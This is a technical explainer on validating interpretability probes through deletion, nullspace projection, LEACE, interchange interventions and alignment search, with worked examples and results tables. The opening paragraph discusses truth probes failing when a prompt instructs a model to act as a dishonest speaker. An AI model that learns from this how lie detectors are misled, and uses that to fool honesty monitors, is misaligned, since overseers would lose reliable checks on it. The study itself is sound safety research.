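Researchers can test which feature a truth probe reads by keeping the statements fixed and changing what the prompt implies about the speaker. A probe that detects truth should give the same answers, while one that follows the speaker's beliefs or the user's expectations should give different ones. Ying and colleagues came close to this design by combining true and false statements with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies. With these labels,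 a probe that detects only factual truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detects whether a statement meets the user's expectations should have an AUROC near 1.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on these "lies", a result that fits neither description. A probe trained on the "lies" scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to treat true statements as dishonest. A single instruction made probes that had transferred across five kinds of truth nearly useless.

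## Removing what the probe found

To test whether a network uses what a probe found, researchers delete it while the network runs and check whether the output gets worse.

### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used the control datasets that Belinkov describes to show why such a test is needed. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained some networks only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They trained others on the same number of pairs drawn from the full dataset, which mixes tenses. They repeated this with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and again with singular objects.

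They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict each property, where guessing gives 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

| Property | Varied in the network's training | Constant in the network's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

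Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points across four kinds of network. Memorising words cannot explain the scores, because the probes' training and test sentences used different verbs and nouns for that property.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

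In an artificial version of the task, a network judged whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect its presence well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training apparently does little to remove irrelevant information when the network has enough capacity to keep it.

### Deleting one direction

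The simplest test of use deletes the probe's direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h · w measures how far the activation h lies along it. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h · w = 2, and subtracting 2w from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Because h′ has no component along w, the original probe now gives every input the same score. The later layers then run on h′ instead of h. If the network's accuracy drops sharply, researchers usually conclude that it relies on the property, and if accuracy barely changes, that it does not.

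Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations. The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Each learned to track parity (whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even), track bracket depth (the number of brackets currently open), or combine a series of permutations. Jiang used five architectures, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention.

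The refitted probes regained almost all of their accuracy. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. A probe with several labels has several directions, and the new probe recovered even when Jiang deleted all of them.

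Jiang explains this with an activation that contains a yes-or-no property y twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe happens to use the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. The network's accuracy then depends on which copy the later layers use:

| Later layers use | Network after the deletion | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
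| First entry | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Second entry | Works as before | Fails | Succeeds |

The network relies on y in both cases, but an ablation that deletes only the first entry would suggest otherwise in the second.

On bracket depth, the transformer lost close to a third of its task accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction, while the losses on parity and permutations were at most 4.9%. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so these small losses are less certain than the refitting results.) Deleting random directions along which the activations varied just as much barely reduced accuracy, so a large drop does show that the network depends on the deleted direction. It does not show that the network would fail without the property, because the property was still there after the deletion.

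Refitting the probe after an ablation can also prevent a false negative. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that ablating a truth direction left the property decodable at 0.91 to 1.00 in one layer, so the study draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

Jiang describes another reason that deleting a probe's direction can have almost no effect even if the model uses the information. Researchers often rescale the entries of the activations to equal variance before training a probe. To convert the probe's weights back, they divide each one by the entry's standard deviation, so an entry that hardly varies can dominate the direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it barely changed the activations, so the 0.02% drop that followed is not evidence about whether the model uses parity.

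### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove every copy that a linear probe can read, researchers can repeat the deletion. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the standard method, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete all of the probe's directions from the activations. What remains lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of activations to which its weights give a score of zero.
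3. Train a new probe on the result.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

In Jiang's example, one round would delete the first entry and another the second. Real activations need many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors to remove the distinction between words associated with men and words associated with women. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only what linear probes can find.

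### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties a probe finds. They removed six properties, including grammatical ones, from its last layer and measured how well it could still predict words.

Deleting a property can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use that property, so the test needs two controls. Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions to check whether any deletion of that size would do as much damage. They also gave the model the property's correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer, to check whether the deletion had removed other information too. If the model had lost only the property, its accuracy should recover.

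Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (The score is so high because the word was visible in the input.) The results, in percent except for the number of directions, were as follows:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
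| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could easily find the start and end of phrases, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much deleting a property affected word prediction.

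A null result applies only to the layer where researchers made the deletion. In another version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word and deleted the properties from earlier layers. Phrase boundaries then mattered somewhat, mostly in the middle layers, so the model may have finished using them before the last layer.

The effect of deleting part-of-speech information also differed between parts of speech in a way that makes sense. With the word hidden, deleting the 12 tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the hidden word's tag helps more when it is a determiner because there are few determiners to choose from and thousands of nouns.

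The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Deleting this property removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Returning the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other information. When the word was hidden, deleting the property and deleting random directions both gave 4.67% accuracy.

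### Choosing better directions

Iterative projection deletes so many directions partly because a probe's direction can be a poor choice of direction to delete. Suppose the activation is h = (y + n, n), where y is +1 or −1 and n is unrelated noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and gives y. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves (y/2 + n, y/2 + n). A new probe can still read y perfectly from the sign of either entry.

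The average activation is (1, 0) when y is +1 and (−1, 0) when y is −1, so the averages differ only in the first entry. Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, n), which contains no information about y. One deletion is enough if it makes the two averages equal, because no linear probe can then have a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

Mean projection uses this idea. For each label, it deletes the difference between the average activation with that label and the average of the rest. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), mean projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, while disturbing other relations between words less. *LEACE* (2023) derives a more exact version. This method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that correlate with the labels,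 then reverses the rescaling. It changes the activations as little as possible, and for a yes-or-no property it removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. The guarantee concerns expected loss, so a linear probe may still rank examples better than chance.

The choice of method changes the results of amnesic probing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments on BERT. The table gives word accuracy in percent, compared with 94.1% before deletion:

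| Property | Iterative: directions | Property deleted | Random deletion | Mean projection: directions | Property deleted | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With iterative projection, random deletion did more harm than deleting the property in two of the three cases, so the test could not show that BERT used either property. Mean projection lowered a probe's accuracy about as much as iterative projection did, but random deletions of the same size were nearly harmless. Adding the labels back restored word-prediction accuracy to about 97%. The improved test supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words, but removing those relations lowers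 word-prediction accuracy by about 15 points instead of 85. LEACE produced the same pattern, with somewhat smaller losses.

### Deleting the whole subspace

Jiang repeated the ablations with iterative projection and compared each one with the deletion of a random subspace of the same size. The results are relative drops:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

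For instance, if accuracy on parity falls from 100% to 60%, the relative drop is 40/50 = 0.8. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task for parity and permutations, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. Deleting a single direction had suggested that these networks hardly used the property.

Jiang also tested two larger models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which had learned from ordinary text before Jiang fine-tuned them on the tasks. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 dimensions gave these relative drops:

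| Model and task | Probe's subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia, bracket depth | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, bracket depth | 0.71 | 0.10 |

New probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so the deletion was incomplete and Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds. The drops also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. For bracket depth in Pythia, much of the damage came from deleting a third of the activation.

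In the parity tests, the property Jiang deleted was the answer the network had to give, and the deletion was at or near the last layer. If no linear probe can read the answer there, the output weights can hardly read it either. The large drop mostly confirms that the deletion worked, and that the output weights had been reading a different copy from the one the probe found.

Bracket depth in the small transformer is a better test because Jiang deleted it after the first layer, with three more layers to follow. Deleting 32 of the 128 dimensions caused a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random dimensions. The later layers could not make up for the loss, which is good evidence that they used the deleted dimensions.

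Jiang also found that the layer where a probe is most accurate need not be the one where deleting its direction does the most damage. For bracket depth in Pythia, the probe was most accurate at the last of the twelve layers (98.8%), but deletion did the most damage at the eighth. In Mamba, the probe reached 99.0% at the last of 24 layers, but deletion there reduced accuracy by only 0.7% in relative terms, compared with 46% at the twentieth layer. Each comparison deleted a single direction, so the results show where the network is sensitive to that deletion, but not where it relies on the property most.

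### Removing a property the network never used

Deletion can also give a false positive. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the target feature alone would allow perfect accuracy.

Suppose the first entry of an activation indicates whether a sentence contains a negation, and the second whether it contradicts another sentence. Positive numbers mean yes. Sentences with a negation have the activations (1, 1) or (3, −1), and sentences without one have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). A probe for negation could use the first entry alone, and the nearest examples would then be 1 unit from its boundary. If the probe weights both entries equally, that distance grows to about 1.41. Common training methods favour larger distances, so they produce the probe that uses both entries.

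Deleting the mixed direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A classifier that uses only the second entry can no longer detect whether these sentences contradict another one. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher might conclude that the classifier relied on negation.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property was constant, much as Ravichander and colleagues had, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. The researchers then applied iterative projection, with probes trained on data where the property correlated with the task. In an experiment on contradictions, removing negation eventually reduced the classifier, at every level of correlation, to guessing. On two tasks with tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. When the property and the task were uncorrelated, accuracy did not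 collapse for any of the three classifiers.

Stopping the deletion early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted property was sentence length. The classifier had ignored length before the deletion, but by the time its accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

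Comparing with random directions would not expose this error, since random directions rarely overlap with the task's own feature. A better check is to give the classifier the correct labels for the removed property. If the classifier had lost its own feature, labels for whether each sentence contains a negation would restore only as much accuracy as the correlation between negation and the task allows, so it would not fully recover. Researchers can also train the probe on data in which the property and the task are independent.

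### Why deleting selective units may do little harm

Before researchers routinely deleted directions, many switched off individual units (single entries of an activation). *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports such experiments on four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. Switching off the units that probes identified as most selective did little or no harm. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the harm better than selectivity alone.

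Other studies found larger effects. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. The results may differ partly because the studies measure accuracy differently. Removing a unit that helps the network recognize bedrooms can greatly lower accuracy on bedrooms while barely changing average accuracy across all classes.

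Redundancy is another explanation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing one unit at a time can understate the importance of a feature that many units share. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off one of the units that distinguish grammatical words from content words hardly changed a language model's predictions. The study recommends deleting the feature's direction, which removes it from all the units at once. According to Jiang's results, even a direction may be only one of several copies of the feature.

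Some of what a probe reads may still be irrelevant to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features and identified those that a truth probe relied on most. According to the model's gradients, some of these features also strongly influenced its true-or-false answer. Removing this group changed far more answers than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Most of the changes were from "true" to "false", whatever the correct answer was, so these features controlled the answer without making it more accurate.

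### What survives deletion, and what deletion breaks

Deleting all linear information about a property may still leave the property in a form that later layers can use. In the toy problem of whether two entries u and v are equal, the average activation is the same for equal and unequal pairs, so LEACE would delete nothing, even though two ReLU units can compute the answer. Jiang may have found a real case in one Mamba network trained on parity. Deleting 23 directions from the last layer left new linear probes at chance, but the network still solved the task. Methods for removing nonlinear information exist, but Jiang cites evidence that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe does not reliably block another.

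Later layers may also compute the property again from other information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The activations still indicated each word's identity, which largely determines its part of speech. If deletion has no effect on the output, researchers should also probe the later layers.

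Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that removal can be incomplete. They tried to delete information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from BERT's last layer, then checked the result with separate nonlinear probes trained on unedited activations. If the information were completely removed, a probe should assign 50% probability to each option. After iterative projection, the probes still assigned about 83% to one option on average.

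Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion itself is partly responsible, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The edited activations may be unlike any the probes were trained on, which makes the probes' predictions hard to interpret. BERT's output layer receives the same activations, so a drop in BERT's accuracy could also come partly from the edit itself. Deleting random directions controls for some of this damage, but it may not produce equally unusual activations.

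## Changing what the probe found

Researchers can change a property to another value instead of deleting it, which gives a clearer prediction about the output. Suppose a probe classifies the subject of "The boy with the keys ... the door" as singular, and researchers edit the activation until the probe classifies it as plural. If the network uses this information, it should now give a higher probability to "lock" than to "locks". Intervention faithfulness is how closely the output after such an edit matches the output expected from the ground truth.

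### Copying a value from another input

Researchers can take the new value from a second input, which guarantees that it is one the network actually produces. This is an interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on a source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation at one layer and position.
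2. Run the model on a base input, "The Colosseum is in", up to the same point.
3. Replace the base activation with the saved one.
4. Run the remaining layers and see which word the model predicts.

If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation contained something that determines the city. But it may also have contained everything else the model had worked out about the Eiffel Tower. To test a probe's direction, researchers copy only the component along that direction:

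h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (0, 5), the components along v are 2 for the base and 4 for the source. The edit therefore adds 2v to h_base, giving h′ = (3.2, 2.6). This activation has the source's component along v and otherwise matches the base activation.

Interchange interventions can also test a hypothesis about intermediate steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it adds the first two before adding the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, then copy the part of the activation that should hold the first sum from the source run into the base run. If they are right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Copying nothing would give 6, and copying everything would give 15.

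The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the fraction of cases in which the edited network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable is stored from the effects of interventions. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout:

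1. Choose a rotation of the activation space at random, and pick k of the rotated coordinates to stand for the variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, rotate both activations, copy the k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error, and repeat.

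If k is 1, this amounts to learning the direction v in the formula above. Researchers originally had to find a suitable k by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k along with the rotation.

The original study found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. The representation of equality could not be broken down into parts, but the representation of entailment turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words' identities. So even a perfect alignment does not prove that the network stores the variable itself rather than the information needed to compute it.

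### Accurate probes whose edits fail

A probe learns its direction from labels, without any information about how the direction affects the output. Emneby and colleagues tested whether the success of a probe's edits depends on the fitting method. They compared a linear probe fitted by ordinary least squares, a ridge probe and distributed alignment search. A ridge probe minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty that discourages large weights. With λ = 0, it is the same as ordinary least squares.

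They first used the Mess3 network, where the correct next-token probabilities follow exactly from the belief about the hidden state. They calculated the change to the activation that would move the probe's reading from one belief to another, made that change, and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for the new belief. They repeated this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones.

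Emneby and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit would give the decade. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions that change this model's answers about birth years, so a failed edit would point to a problem with the probe. At the last token of the name in layer 8, Emneby and colleagues copied the component along each direction from a source person to a base person. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the predicted digit should move from 2 to 8. They measured the output as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them.

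| | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years, least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Birth years, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth years, alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

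(The "probe error" for alignment search comes from a linear probe fitted to the coordinates it found.)

In both cases, the least-squares probe is the best at decoding the property but the worst at changing the output. On birth years, its intervention loss of 13.7 equals the loss without intervention. The ridge probe and alignment search halve that loss. Their typical error is still about two and a half decades, compared with 3.7 with no edit, so even the best directions give only partial control.

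The results in the table don't separate training data from test data. On Mess3 this matters little, because the data included every sequence of up to eight tokens. On birth years it makes the least-squares probe look more accurate than it is, because that probe fit 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the names, its error was 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. A held-out test would therefore have revealed the problem in Llama, but not on Mess3. There, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was 0.0004, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet edits made with the least-squares probe still failed.

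The researchers also chose the ridge penalty by intervention loss, the same measure they used to compare the probes. This gives the ridge probe some advantage, but they chose from only about a dozen candidates, all fitted to the labels alone. Chance alone is unlikely to put any of these within 30 degrees of the direction from alignment search, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

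### Why least squares favours quiet directions

The weights explain why the edits failed. Emneby and colleagues describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. The best weight for each component then doesn't depend on the others. Let z be an example's coordinate along one component and f its target value, both measured from their averages. The probe minimises

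Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

over n examples. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf, and dividing by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance is between z and f, and the variance is that of z. When λ is 0, a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into a large weight. Suppose an activation has one loud direction, along which it varies a lot, and one quiet direction:

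| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, λ/n = 0 | Weight, λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The penalty hardly affects the weight on the loud direction but makes the weight on the quiet one a thousand times smaller.

The unpenalised probe's large weight on the quiet coordinate does little harm to its predictions. That coordinate typically deviates from its average by 0.01, which shifts the prediction by about 0.1, while the loud coordinate shifts it by about 1. But the large weight directs most of the edit along the quiet direction. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by 1 moves the activation by 0.1 along the quiet direction and only 0.005 along the loud one, so if the network uses only the loud direction, the edit has almost no effect. The equivalent edit with the penalised probe moves the activation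 by about 2.05 along the loud direction, roughly 400 times as far.

In a sample of n names, even a component unrelated to birth year has a small covariance with it by chance, typically of size σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component's coordinate and of birth year. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a least-squares weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance within three standard errors of zero.

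Chance cannot explain the covariance on Mess3, because the data were complete, but Emneby and colleagues leave open where it came from. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the sum of the squared weights. The rescaling that Jiang described has much the same effect, since it can let an entry that hardly varies dominate a probe's direction.

Several directions might affect the output together even if none does so alone. To test this, the researchers ran alignment search on Llama using only the 100 components that the least-squares probe weighted most heavily. The search found no direction that changed the output.

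As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets no weight. In Llama, the ridge probe gave little weight to the highest-variance component, whose variance was 25,570. Too strong a penalty made the edits worse again.

The formula explains why least squares can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find what the network uses. It also assumes numerical targets, while most probes predict categories. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty that gives such probes the best accuracy on validation data. On Mess3, the equivalent method would have favoured the least-squares probe over the ridge probe, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the edits instead.

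### Completeness and intervention selectivity

An edit that leaves the output unchanged may have failed to change the property, and one that changes the output may have done so by changing something else. Canby and colleagues measure both problems with validation probes, which they train on different data than the probes that guide the edits. In their sentences, the verb should agree with the subject ("boy"), not the noun just before the verb ("keys"). In the validation data, whether one noun was singular or plural was independent of the other, so a probe for one noun's number could not rely on the other noun.

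Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. For a property with two values, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. Intervention selectivity measures how well the edit preserved the other property:

intervention selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's probabilities) / (largest possible change)

For example, if the validation probe gives "keys" a 90% probability of being plural before the edit and 60% afterwards, the change is 0.3. The largest possible change is 0.9, so the intervention selectivity is 0.67.

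Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a measure of reliability, their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × intervention selectivity / (completeness + intervention selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect intervention selectivity but almost no completeness. The harmonic mean of the two is near zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

They tested six methods on BERT's last layer. AlterRep uses the same kind of linear probes as iterative nullspace projection, but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting their directions. Three nonlinear methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) use the gradient of a probe with hidden layers to find a small change that alters its answer. The other two methods delete the property. These were the scores at each method's most reliable setting:

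| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear edit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear edit | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear edit | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

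Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. BERT originally ranked the correct verb above the wrong one in 98.6% of sentences. At most settings, AlterRep reversed that order almost every time, as expected for a model that uses the subject's number. However, the nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best only in the last three.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, extended the comparison to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They used one part of the data for designing the edits, another for training the validation probes and a third for the final test. They also proposed a method called HDMI, which does not use a probe to make the edit. It moves the activation in the direction that most increases the model's preference for the new verb over the old one. On the same kind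 of sentences, the reliability scores were as follows:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |

AlterRep's completeness on Pythia was nearly perfect (0.995), but its intervention selectivity was only 0.32. Without the selectivity measure, AlterRep would have looked like the best method for that model.

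HDMI's scores show that it controls the output well, but they are weak evidence about how the model works. The method chooses a direction that will change the verb, so a changed verb does not show that the model normally relies on the subject's number. Completeness is also limited, because it only measures whether the edit changes another probe's prediction. If that probe gives large weights to the same quiet directions, an edit could be complete without affecting the network.

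### A dormant pathway

An edit can also produce the right output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that outputs its input unchanged. It converts an input x into three units with values (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The input therefore reaches the output through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning that it does not affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero.

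Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, and copy the component along a direction that combines the first two units equally:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base, unit 3 copied from source | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base, combined direction copied from source | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both edits give the source's output for any pair of inputs, so the combined direction would get a perfect score on an interchange test. But it works only because the difference in unit 1 changes unit 2, which then takes a value it never has on real inputs.

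Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to fill in "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

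The researchers used alignment search to find a direction for the position of the names, once in the hidden units of this MLP layer and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and places. The scores give the percentage by which each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

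| What they copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its connected part | 14% | 128% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP layer, the learned direction had a large effect, but copying the whole activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also removed most of its effect, as in the toy network. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected because its output has only 768 dimensions, so alignment search can find many disconnected directions. The search found a more effective direction even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones.

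The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later layers, so the direction's "connected part" here means the part that three of the later heads can use. Every earlier contribution at that position must pass through the residual stream, so the edit cannot create a path that bypasses it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

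Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the toy network by different axes can make the combined direction the one that carries the signal. They also acknowledge that the MLP layer might contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, though they consider this less likely. In either case, the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the answer on ordinary inputs, so the 47% does not measure its normal contribution.

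### When one direction does more than the whole activation

In the residual stream, the learned direction also changed the preference more than the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each entry. For small differences, copying the component along a direction d changes the output by

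effect of d = (g · d)(d · Δ)

This effect, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equals g · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so that copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and g changes the output by 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. The more effective edit also changes the second entry of the activation by 0.354, although both inputs have the same value there.

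Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect on 90 tasks in fourteen models. They first used the activation just before the output, where copying the whole activation must have the same effect as changing the input. They trained alignment search with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger change. The learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained it with a squared error that penalised overshooting, the median deviation from the true effect was 3%. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective.

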